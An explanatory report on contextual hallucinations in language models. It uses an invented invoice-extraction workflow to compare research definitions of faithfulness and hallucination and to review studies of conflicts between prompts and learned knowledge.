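# Contextual hallucinations in language models: outputs that contradict or ignore the prompt, and what they cost in deterministic automation

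## How a language model uses its prompt, and what an automated workflow expects

A contextual hallucination is a language model output that contradicts, ignores or adds to what the prompt states, when the task was to rely on the prompt. Examples include a contract summary that gives the wrong notice period and a form that the model fills in with a date that appears nowhere in the document. A person who checks the output against the document can catch such errors, but companies also use language models in automated workflows where nobody reads the output. One program sends the model a document, and another program acts on whatever comes back.

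In this invented example, a supplier sends a firm an invoice with a total due of €1,480.00. A few lines above the total, the invoice lists a previous balance of €1,840.00, which the firm has already paid. The payment terms are 45 days. The supplier has charged VAT at 18%, although the legal rate is 19%, and has left out the purchase-order number. The firm's software sends the invoice text to a language model and instructs it to return these five fields as structured data, meaning named fields with values in a format other software can parse. A payment program then pays the bill.

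### Tokens, the context window and sampling

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or sometimes a single character. For Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model family, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Each model has a fixed list of possible tokens, called its vocabulary. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens.

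The model itself is a large neural network that does next-token prediction. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network computes a new set of probabilities for the longer text. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes this core idea as "astonishingly simple": the query and the answer written so far determine the prediction of the next token. For a prompt $c$ and an answer of $n$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

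$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t \mid c,\,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Every factor depends on the tokens already drawn. Suppose the model is writing the total due and the software has drawn "1," and then "840". With "1,840" already in place, the model will likely predict ".00" next. The loop does not go back and revise the amount, though a model that writes out its reasoning before answering may correct itself a few lines later.

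Words far back in the text can matter as much as the latest ones. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* gives the example of a scene set in a bar. A predictor that uses only the last few words misses the setting, so "three course menu" becomes a possible continuation. Similarly, only the label "previous balance" distinguishes the €1,840.00 beside it from other amounts on the invoice.

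A language model's context window holds all the text the model can refer to while it generates an answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that this includes the prompt and the response itself, along with any reasoning the model writes before its final answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. A one-page invoice of 2,000 characters takes up roughly 570 tokens, so either window has room for it and more than a thousand others, and a lack of space will not cause errors in processing it.

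The step in which the software draws a token is called sampling, and it brings chance into the process. Temperature is the setting that controls how much. The network first gives each token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ enters when the software turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that after "1," only two tokens are possible, and that at $T=1$ the correct one, "480", has a probability of 90% and "840" has 10%. At $T=0.5$ the probability of "480" rises to almost 99%, and at $T=2$ it falls to 75%. As $T$ approaches 0, the software picks the top-scoring token practically every time. Small chances of drawing a different token add up over a long answer. If the five fields take 60 tokens and the top token has a probability of 99.9% at each step, the chance of drawing it every time is about 94%.

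The usual advice, which teaching material from the University of New Mexico reports as standard across the documentation, is to keep the temperature low for factual tasks and structured output and raise it for creative writing. The same material gives 0.7 as the default in most applications. Some of the strongest current models no longer let developers set the temperature. According to Anthropic, developers must leave it out of requests to Claude Fable 5.2. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the same applies to GPT-6 models when their reasoning is on, and on GPT-6 Astra it is always on. Anthropic also warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

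### Two sources of information, one prediction

The probabilities depend on the text in the window and on the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers have the network predict the next word across enormous collections of text, such as books, encyclopedias and web pages, and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. Anthropic explains that the ability to recite facts emerged as a side effect of learning to predict text. A model's learned knowledge is what it absorbed in training and can produce without any source. Researchers call it parametric knowledge, after the parameters.

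A model needs learned knowledge to recognize "amount payable" as another name for the total due, or "1.480,00" as the continental way of writing the same figure. Learned knowledge also includes general facts about invoices, such as that the VAT rate in this country is 19%, that many suppliers ask for payment within 30 days, and what a purchase-order number looks like. The firm wants the model to use learned knowledge to find its way around the page, but to take every value from the page itself. Nothing in the network enforces this separation, because it computes a single probability for each token from both the invoice and the learned knowledge.

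The mixture can also change within a single output. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) presents a way to measure it in the explanations that models write alongside their answers. The method estimates how much the prompt and learned knowledge contribute at each step, and puts the difference on a scale from −1, where the prompt dominates, to +1, where learned knowledge dominates.

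The output text does not show where an answer came from. If the model returns "19" for the VAT rate, the token is the same whether the model copied it from a page in the prompt or recalled it from training. Finding the origin requires looking inside the network. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) did this in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They picked out names in Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could produce each name without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted every mention of the name, so the answer had to come from learned knowledge. Otherwise, they left the name in, so the answer had to come from the prompt. The model then completed a sentence that called for the name.

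Brink and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, on the network's internal activations during these answers to tell the two cases apart. It reached a macro-F1 of up to 0.96, a score that weighs both cases equally and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers that used only the wording of the passages reached about 0.65 to 0.67. An answer's origin therefore leaves a clear trace in the activations, but the firm with the invoice cannot see them. A customer who rents a commercial model over the internet receives text without the activations, and each new model would need its own probe. According to OpenAI, the GPT-6 models do not return the probabilities of the tokens they produce when reasoning is on. A user who wants to know what shaped a reply can "make some guesses", in Anthropic's words.

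When the passage and learned knowledge were each enough to answer a question, the probe traced 87.1% of the answers to the passage, a strong preference for the prompt. The exceptions did little harm in this test because both sources gave the same answer. For the invoice's VAT line, the two sources give different answers, so an answer from learned knowledge would contradict the prompt.

### The invoice as a fixed-input task

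Reading the five fields off the invoice is what Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, call a specific task, or more plainly, a fixed-input task. The input is fixed, the program issues the prompt once per run, and a definite rule determines whether the answer is right. Their examples include slot extraction (pulling a named value out of a text), looking up a reference, and finding a particular word or number. Writing a friendly reply to the supplier would not qualify, since many different replies would be acceptable. They also model these tasks formally, which lets them calculate what repeated runs achieve.

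The rule that decides is the correctness criterion. For the invoice it has five parts:

| Field | On the invoice | Right answer | Wrong answers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total due | €1,480.00 | 1480.00 | 1840.00, the previous balance |
| Previous balance | €1,840.00 | 1840.00 | 1480.00, the total due |
| Payment terms in days | 45 | 45 | 30, the more customary term |
| VAT rate in per cent | 18 | 18 | 19, the legal rate |
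| Purchase-order number | absent | "not stated" | any number, or a blank |

The fields need slightly different rules. The rule for amounts compares values and ignores formatting, so "1480" and "1480.00" count as the same answer. The rule for the missing purchase-order number compares text. Benchmarks for this kind of work also use different rules for different fields. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and Kiela, 2026) contains 35 PDF documents with 12,867 fields to check, and its schema (the formal description of the output) specifies how to score each field.

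The VAT rate is the field people are most likely to disagree about. A good bookkeeper would notice that 18% is wrong, and some people might want the model to do at least as well. The bookkeeper would still record what the supplier charged and query it, rather than write 19 in the ledger. The same division of labour works in software. The model returns 18, ordinary code compares it with the legal rate, and the payment stops until somebody has called the supplier. If the model returns 19, the check passes and the supplier's mistake is missing from the record. A firm that also wants the model to assess the tax can ask for that in a separate field.

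The purchase-order field needs a rule because there is no number to return. Returning "not stated" is a form of abstention, which means declining to give a value. The criterion requires those words because a blank could also mean that the model skipped the field or that the output broke off. The prompt has to include this rule too, since without it a blank would be a reasonable response.

In a benchmark, people have worked out the correct values beforehand, so a program can apply the criterion automatically. The firm has no such answer key when a new invoice arrives. If it did, it would not need the model. The invoice still has one right answer, which anyone could find in a minute by reading the page.

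### Two meanings of "deterministic"

People call this sort of work deterministic automation, but "deterministic" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A task is deterministic if each input has one right answer, and a program is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. Neither property implies the other. A deterministic program could return the same wrong total due, such as 1840.00, on every run.

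Rautenberg and Schippkus rely on the difference between a deterministic workflow and a model whose answers can vary, and they treat each call to the model as a random draw. One of their deterministic test tasks asks for the sixth word of "She wore a bright red striped shirt to the party." The only correct answer is "striped", which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, returned in 46% of 10,000 runs.

Making the model more repeatable would not by itself make it more accurate. Suppose that at $T=1$ the model gives the wrong token "840" a probability of 60% and the right token "480" a probability of 40%. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the wrong token's probability to 98%. The output then hardly varies, but it is wrong on nearly every run instead of 60% of them.

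"Deterministic" also has a looser use. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes a tool that returns "deterministic JSON", JSON being the usual format for structured data. The tool guarantees that the output has the declared fields, each with a value of the right type, so the payment program can always parse it. This doesn't guarantee that the values are correct, since an output of 1840.00 would parse even if the amount on the invoice were 1480.00.

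Deterministic automation here means a workflow in which each input has one right answer and software acts on the model's outputs. The model may still vary from run to run, but the payment program at the end of the workflow always pays the amount it is given. If it receives 1840.00 as the total due, it transfers €1,840.00, which is €360 too much.

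## What counts as a contextual hallucination, and how it differs from a factual one

Whether an answer matches the document is a separate question from whether it is true. Suppose a supplier charges 18% VAT on an invoice when the legal rate is 19%. A model asked for the invoice's VAT rate makes a contextual error if it returns 19, because the supplier did not charge that rate. If it returns 18, it reports the invoice correctly but repeats the invoice's factual error.

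The invoice is the source in this task, meaning the document or data in the prompt that the answer is supposed to rest on. An answer is faithful if the source supports it and nothing in the source conflicts with it. Returning 18 is faithful. Returning 19 is unfaithful, and therefore a contextual hallucination, even though 19% is the legal rate. A factual hallucination is an output that is false of the world, whatever the prompt says. An answer can contain either error, both or neither. The payment terms supply the two missing cases, assuming that the firm's contract with the supplier also gives 45 days:

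| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the invoice | Payment terms of 45 days, as printed and as agreed | VAT at 18%, as printed, although the legal rate is 19% |
| Unfaithful to the invoice | VAT at 19%, the legal rate, which the invoice does not show | Payment terms of 30 days, which nobody printed or agreed |

Contextual hallucinations are in the bottom row and factual ones in the right-hand column. The cell for 18% needs a caveat, because whether the number is true depends on what it refers to. "18" is false as the legal rate but true as the rate the supplier charged, which is what the firm asked for.

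Published examples of true but unfaithful answers tend to look odd, because they need a source that is plainly wrong. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of model-written summaries that human annotators checked for errors, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A model that answers "water is odorless" is hallucinating by the paper's definition. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, uses a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. When asked where the Games took place according to the document, the model answers Paris.

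For an output to count as a contextual hallucination, the task must also have required the model to rely on the prompt. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats additions to what the prompt contains as acceptable or even necessary in creative writing and open-ended dialogue. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that researchers working on document summarization and data-to-text generation tolerated very little hallucination. Dialogue researchers were more relaxed, because a chat system also has to keep its user engaged. Reading five fields off an invoice clearly belongs with the stricter tasks, summarization and data-to-text generation.

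### What it takes to find each error

A person can identify a contextual hallucination using only the prompt and the output. Anyone with the invoice can see that €1,840.00 is labeled "previous balance", so it is the wrong figure for the total due. But to check whether 18% is a lawful tax rate, they have to look up the tax law.

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) checked faithfulness and factuality separately. Their annotators first compared 2,500 one-sentence summaries with the BBC articles behind them and marked every phrase that the article did not support. In a second round, annotators judged whether the unfaithful machine-written summaries were still true, with access to the article and outside resources such as Wikipedia and Google Search.

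Checking an output against outside evidence raises difficulties that checking it against the source avoids. Somebody has to choose the authority, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* that open questions have no single authoritative reference. Facts also change. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks for the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo. The answer matches the training data but has been wrong since the Paris Games. A VAT rate can also go out of date, but the figure printed on an old invoice stays the same.

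### Four forms of the error, and which ones authors dispute

A model that returns an invoice's previous balance as the total due contradicts the invoice, which gives a different figure for that field. Hardly anyone disputes that such contradictions are contextual hallucinations, but authors disagree about what else the term covers.

An omission leaves out something that the source states and the task calls for, as when the model returns four fields but drops the payment terms. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of eleven kinds of hallucination with models trained to detect them, includes omission when the task requires a complete and accurate account of the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) also includes cases where a model omits crucial details of a document. But Zhang and colleagues list incompleteness as a separate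 problem. Their example is a model that correctly gives the first two steps for changing a tyre but leaves out the other two.

Much of this disagreement disappears in structured output. A model that misses the invoice's payment terms will often return "not stated", because the prompt tells it to write that when a value is absent. The invoice does state the terms, so the answer contradicts it as well as omitting them. The disagreement remains only when the field is missing from the output altogether.

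The invented purchase-order number is an unsupported addition. Zhang and colleagues report a real case in which they gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple his mentor had returned to in Japan. The model named Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mentioned.

An addition counts as a hallucination only if the source neither states nor implies it. Maynez and colleagues exclude paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. If the firm asked for the due date and the model added 45 days to the invoice date, the answer would be faithful even though that date doesn't appear in the document. There is disagreement about whether an unsupported addition counts as a hallucination when it happens to be true.

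In the last form, the model disregards an instruction. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give the example of a user who asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and is told that the capital is Paris. The reply is true and contradicts no document, but it isn't a translation. Huang and colleagues class it as a hallucination, and Xu and colleagues also include outputs with the wrong format, length or tone.

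*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations from failures to follow instructions, at least for agents, which are models that act in an environment such as a web page. Under its definition, an agent hallucinates when it has a false belief about the environment. If its beliefs are correct but it ignores the goal, it makes an instruction-following error. The invoice example includes both kinds of error. A model that returns "EUR 1480" when the prompt asked for a bare number has broken a formatting rule but read the page correctly. Returning a blank instead of "not stated" is more serious because it leaves the meaning of the answer unclear.

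### How the terms changed meaning

According to Ji and colleagues, the term "hallucination" first appeared in computer vision, where it described something useful, such as filling in detail to sharpen a blurry image. Liu and colleagues trace its use for language errors to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. In language research, the term therefore referred to a contextual error from the start, since the original sentence was the only reference for checking the translation.

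Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations in summaries by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, one article in their study named Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and a model's summary called him the former mayor. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document. Another summary of the same article gave the candidate Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which appears nowhere in the text.

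Two years later, a survey by Ji and colleagues defined the same two terms differently. In the survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The two sets of definitions often agree, which may be why later papers tend to treat them as one, but they disagree about the VAT rate. The number 19 is extrinsic under the earlier definition because it comes from outside the invoice, but intrinsic under the survey's definition because it contradicts the printed 18.

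Huang and colleagues thought the older pair too narrow for general-purpose models, which people often question without supplying any document. They proposed separating factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts or can't be verified, from faithfulness hallucinations, which they divided into three types. Instruction inconsistency includes the failed translation, context inconsistency means the output conflicts with the information provided, and logical inconsistency means the output contradicts itself.

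A survey by Zhang and colleagues, first released in 2023, also sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. An output is "input-conflicting" if it conflicts with the user's instructions or document, and "fact-conflicting" if it conflicts with world knowledge. "Context-conflicting" means that the model contradicts its own earlier output. In the survey's example, a model introduces Adam Silver as commissioner of the NBA and a few sentences later calls him Stern, the name of his predecessor. A wrong total due would be input-conflicting, even though "context-conflicting" sounds like the term for it.

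Later papers use the term both ways. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) still uses it to mean self-contradiction. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) defines a context-conflicting hallucination as one that contradicts context provided by the user. A reader therefore has to check how a paper defines "context-conflicting" before applying its error rate to invoices.

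In 2025, Bang and colleagues redefined "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" again. In their terms, an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the training data. They treat factual error as a separate problem. The model that names Tokyo as the latest host is wrong, but it does not hallucinate under their definition, because its answer agrees with its training data. They argue that the two problems need different remedies, since a model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less but will not know any more facts.

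Applied to three wrong answers about the invoice, the definitions give these results:

| Terms from | 1840.00 as the total due | 19 as the VAT rate | An invented order number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | intrinsic | extrinsic | extrinsic |
| Ji and colleagues | intrinsic | intrinsic | extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | context inconsistency | context inconsistency | context inconsistency |
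| Zhang and colleagues | input-conflicting | input-conflicting | input-conflicting |
| Bang and colleagues | intrinsic | intrinsic | fits both terms |

The last entry is hard to classify because Bang and colleagues count content that the input does not support as "intrinsic", but describe extrinsic content as something the input can neither support nor refute. An invented order number fits both descriptions.

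"Factual hallucination" is the most confusing of these terms because its definitions conflict. Maynez and colleagues use it for information that is factually correct but absent from the document. Returning 19%, which is true, would be a factual hallucination by their definition but not by the one used here, which requires the information to be false.

Researchers have not settled on one way to classify hallucinations. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still divides them into factuality and faithfulness. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses a newer distinction, under which a response is a hallucination if it does not match the evidence the model was supposed to use. This definition comes closest to what the firm needs, since the evidence for its five fields is a single page.

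Liu and colleagues try to fit the competing definitions into one. They say that anyone who uses the word has already made some choices, usually without stating them. One is the reference world $W$, meaning whatever decides what is true for the task, such as a document, a database or the real world. Another is the conflict policy $P$, the rule for which source prevails when two disagree. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, they break the output into a set of individual claims $C(y)$ and label each claim $c$ true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

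$$\exists\, c \in C(y):\; T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

If the policy is that the invoice overrides everything else, the claim "the VAT rate is 19%" counts as false and the model has hallucinated, but if tax law overrides the invoice, the claim counts as true. The formula doesn't determine which policy the firm should adopt, but it does show that two people can disagree about the answer without disagreeing about the model.

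Liu and colleagues label an unverifiable claim "unknown" and do not automatically treat it as a hallucination. If the invoice has no order number but the supplier may have one on file, "The order number is 4471" is unknown, while "The invoice shows order number 4471" is false. The firm's task concerns what the invoice shows, so the invented number is an error under this definition too.

### Whether a true addition is an error

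In 2020, Maynez and colleagues found no consensus on whether a summary may include facts missing from its source. They accepted such additions if they were true and improved the summary. People draw on background knowledge when they write summaries, and this improves a sports report, for example. One article that Maynez and colleagues studied, about the London mayoral race, never gives the year of the election, but the human-written summary and one model-generated summary both say 2016.

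Their data show the risk in that position, because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in the machine-written summaries were erroneous. The systems were early, so the figure is weak evidence about current models. But 76.9% of the human-written summaries also contained material that the article did not support. These summaries were the journalists' introductory sentences, and a journalist could write "President Obama" above an article that never mentions his office. Such sentences count as hallucinated under a strict test of faithfulness, although the researchers presumed them to be factual.

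In *FaithBench*, Bao and colleagues add two labels to the usual choice between faithful and unfaithful. A "benign" hallucination clearly goes beyond the passage, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, and a reader would accept or welcome it. The label "questionable" applies to cases on which people may reasonably disagree. All other hallucinations are "unwanted". These are intrinsic if the passage contradicts them, or extrinsic if they are unsupported and also not factual.

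The finer labels were harder to agree on. Eleven annotators, about half of whom had published on hallucination, labelled 660 summaries from ten models. Their agreement on the clear labels, "consistent" and "unwanted", was 0.748 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate class and benign cases were grouped with consistent ones. Both figures are from after the annotators met to discuss their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

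The choice of labels also changed which model looked best. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unwanted hallucinations, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did better when benign and questionable ones were also counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fourth place to a tie for seventh because annotators considered many of its additions benign. The ranking is of little use now, since it covers 2024 models tested on summaries chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them. But it shows that a comparison of hallucination rates can depend on whether graders count true additions as hallucinations.

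An addition is benign only if a reader can recognize it and welcome it. The firm's workflow has no reader, and a corrected VAT rate would be unwelcome anyway because it hides the supplier's mistake. If the model makes up an order number that happens to match the real one, the firm can't tell it from a wrong guess, since the invoice supports neither. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) takes a similar view of learned knowledge. It classes a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, on the grounds that the model's reasoning has failed even though its answer is right.

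The permissive position is reasonable for a summary that a person will read. Xu and colleagues count unsupported information as a hallucination only when the task requires strict adherence to the context, which is the case for every field on the invoice.

### Whether every wrong answer is a hallucination

A model may return 1840.00 because it mistook one line of the invoice for another. If a person did the same, we would call it misreading, not hallucination. Some researchers want to make this distinction for models too.

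Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" only for cases where the model's picture of the world is wrong. They write, "we do not call every wrong answer a hallucination," and treat planning errors and errors of incentive separately. In a planning error, the model has a basically correct picture but chooses a poor action. In an error of incentive, the model may register its own uncertainty but still answer confidently because training or the prompt pushed it to. These distinctions help customers judge a developer's claim that a method "reduces hallucinations by 40%", because they need to know which failures became rarer before they can expect the same benefit in their own work. Better access to documents, for example, helps a model that lacks a fact but does little for one that plans badly.

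This is difficult to apply from outside the model. The formal test in the same paper examines only the claims in the output. A model that misread the invoice and one that registered its uncertainty but answered anyway would both return 1840.00, and the test would label both answers false. The formula therefore covers more cases than the paper's description of it. Sorting those cases by cause would require access to the model's internals.

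Other authors use "hallucination" far more broadly. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include logically contradictory content as well as false or fabricated content. Huang and colleagues include an arithmetic error in which a model solving an equation correctly reaches $2x=8$ and then concludes that $x=3$. Rautenberg and Schippkus count any wrong answer to a fixed-input task, including a miscounted word.

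The broadest definition comes from a theoretical paper, *Hallucination is Inevitable*, which Cossio summarizes. It assumes a function $f$ that gives the one correct output $f(s)$ for every input $s$. A model $h$ hallucinates if, however much training it has had, some input remains on which its output differs:

$$\forall i\;\exists s:\; h_{[i]}(s)\neq f(s)$$

Here $h_{[i]}$ is the model after stage $i$ of its training. The definition is simple enough to allow a proof. The paper constructs an $f$ that differs from the model's output at every stage on some input, and concludes that no computable model can avoid hallucinating on every such function. But the simplicity also limits what the result means, because any mismatch counts. A model that answers "I don't know" to a question it cannot solve hallucinates just as much as one that invents an answer, though most users would want to tell the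 two apart.

Counting errors can be hard to classify. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asks a model how many times the letter "t" occurs in "Artificial Intelligence", and classes a wrong count as a fact-conflicting hallucination. This is a different group from the one behind the unified definition. But they also say that hallucinations differ from errors that "might simply be syntax or symbol mistakes", and miscounting letters looks very much like a symbol mistake. The label "fact-conflicting" is debatable too, because the phrase is in the prompt and anyone can count its letters without another source.

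The narrow definition is better for research into causes, and the broad one for deciding whether an output is safe to act on. This report uses the broad one because the payment program transfers the same €1,840.00 whether the model misread a line or made up the figure. A contextual hallucination is any answer that the prompt alone shows to be wrong or unsupported, when the task was to rely on the prompt. This includes misreadings and miscounts of the source, omissions of something the task asked for, and unsupported additions, even if they are true. A disregarded instruction counts if it changes what the answer conveys, as the blank order number does. Writing "EUR 1480" instead of "1480" is a formatting error that ordinary code can fix.

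A drawback of this definition is that it doesn't distinguish errors by cause. Returning 19 for the VAT rate and returning 1840.00 for the total due count as the same kind of error, although 19 may well come from learned knowledge and 1840.00 is printed on the page.

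## When learned knowledge overrides the prompt

An invoice gives payment terms of 45 days, but the model returns 30, the term many suppliers allow. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, because the source supports one answer and learned knowledge supports another. Both affect the same output probabilities, so the model is more likely to return the answer with more support overall.

Suppose that the next token is the number of days and that only "45" and "30" have any chance. Without the invoice, the model has only its learned knowledge of invoices in general, and might give "30" a probability of 90% and "45" a probability of 10%. The odds of 45 against 30 are then 1 to 9. Adding the invoice to the prompt multiplies these odds by some factor $s$, which measures how strongly the source favours 45:

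$$\frac{P(45\mid\text{invoice})}{P(30\mid\text{invoice})}=s\cdot\frac{P(45)}{P(30)}$$

If a clear line reading "Payment terms: 45 days" gives $s=900$, the odds of 45 against 30 become 100 to 1, and the model returns 45 about 99% of the time. If the terms are buried in small print and $s$ is only 6, the odds are 2 to 3. The invoice still raises the probability of 45 from 10% to 40%, but 30 remains more likely.

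The equation doesn't specify how the network computes $s$. To find where in the network one answer starts to score clearly higher, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models false statements about capital cities and measured the scores of the true and false capitals after each layer. In every model family, the scores separated decisively only in the second half of the layers. Earlier work had suggested that some attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, promote the prompt's answer while others promote the memorized one. But Fouilhé and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which heads switched roles when the conflict between prompt and memory changed slightly, so adjusting a single head may not reliably suppress learned answers.

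This error is easy to miss in testing. On an invoice with the usual 30-day terms, the page and learned knowledge agree, so the model returns the right number even if $s$ is small. A firm that tests its software on ordinary invoices may see no mistakes until it receives one with unusual terms.

### Two early studies with opposite results

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. They took questions with a passage that answered them and replaced the answer in the passage with another one, usually of the same type. A sentence about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 became a sentence about Taiwan. Asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. They included only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and measured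 its reliance on memory with the memorization ratio:

$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers that give the original name and $p_s$ the share that give the substitute. The main tests used T5, an early language model from Google, after further training on question sets. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, returned the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions did so up to 75%. Larger models did worse, with the memorization ratio on questions close to the training data rising from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

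Training was part of the cause. Longpre and colleagues found that models relied more on memory when their training passages often lacked the answer. Such passages don't help a model answer the question, so it learns to rely on passages less. When the researchers added passages with swapped names to the training data, the memorization ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, reported nearly the opposite. They asked eight models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, a question without any passage, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer from the one the model gave. One passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace. When the prompt contained only passages of this kind, ChatGPT's memorization ratio on questions about people,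 places and works was 3.7%. This means that, among answers matching either its original answer or the passage's, about 96% followed the passage. For the other seven models, the figure was 84% to 98%.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts the two studies, reporting that models ignored the document about 47% of the time in one and followed it about 96% of the time in the other. The 96% figure matches ChatGPT's result. The contrast is real, but the 47% figure is at best a rough summary, since the memorization ratios in the 2021 study range from 1.5% on questions with unfamiliar answers to 50% or more for the largest models.

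The proposed explanation is that swapping a name makes a passage less coherent, because the rest of the text still points to the old answer. In an example from Xie and colleagues, ChatGPT was given a sentence saying that London, "USA's capital, has the Washington Monument", and still answered Washington, D.C. The mention of the monument supports the learned answer even though the sentence contradicts it, which keeps $s$ small, whereas a passage written from scratch contains no such clue.

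The 2023 study also tested this explanation directly by giving the same models both kinds of passage. The models tended to keep the learned answer when the researchers had only swapped names in the passage, and to give it up when the passage was fluent. The change from T5 to chat models therefore can't account for the whole difference between the two studies.

GPT-4 gave its learned answer more often when part of the prompt supported it. Its memorization ratio was 65.4% when one passage supported that answer and one contradicted it, compared with 8.9% when every passage contradicted it. An invoice can contain similarly mixed evidence. If the payment terms on an invoice were 45 days but the supplier's printed footer mentioned "our standard terms of 30 days", the footer would support the learned answer of 30 days.

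### The three-regime explanation and its tests

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations. When a model receives only a contradicting document, the document's quality matters most. When the model has already given its own answer, the outcome depends mainly on how well it has learned the fact. When the instructions specify which source to trust, those instructions outweigh the other influences.

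The experiments used 450 questions, from obscure to famous, and five models. A single false sentence preceded each question, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." In a second version, the model first answered from memory and then saw the sentence. For 100 questions, the prompt also included an instruction either to use only the document or to rely on the model's own knowledge. These are the rates at which the models adopted the false answer:

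| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

The results support the claims about prior answers and instructions. Once the models had given their own answers, they adopted the false one less often for famous facts than for obscure ones. GPT-5.5, for example, adopted 94.6% of the false answers about the least-known subjects and 71.0% of those about the best-known. Only Gemini showed hardly any difference. For most models, the instructions had an even larger effect.

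Llama 4 Maverick fits this account less well. It followed only 72% of the false sentences about famous subjects even when it had not answered first. Some of those sentences were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. In most cases, though, Llama had learned the right answer.

These experiments do not test the claim about document quality, which is meant to reconcile the two early studies. Every false statement had the same blunt form, so the experiments did not compare coherent and incoherent text. The paper lists this as a limitation.

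Fouilhé and colleagues made the missing comparison, at least for open models. When they replaced a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19. But coherence cannot be the only influence. In Pythia 2.8B, an older research model, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the rate of false answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same kind of filler often lowered the rate.

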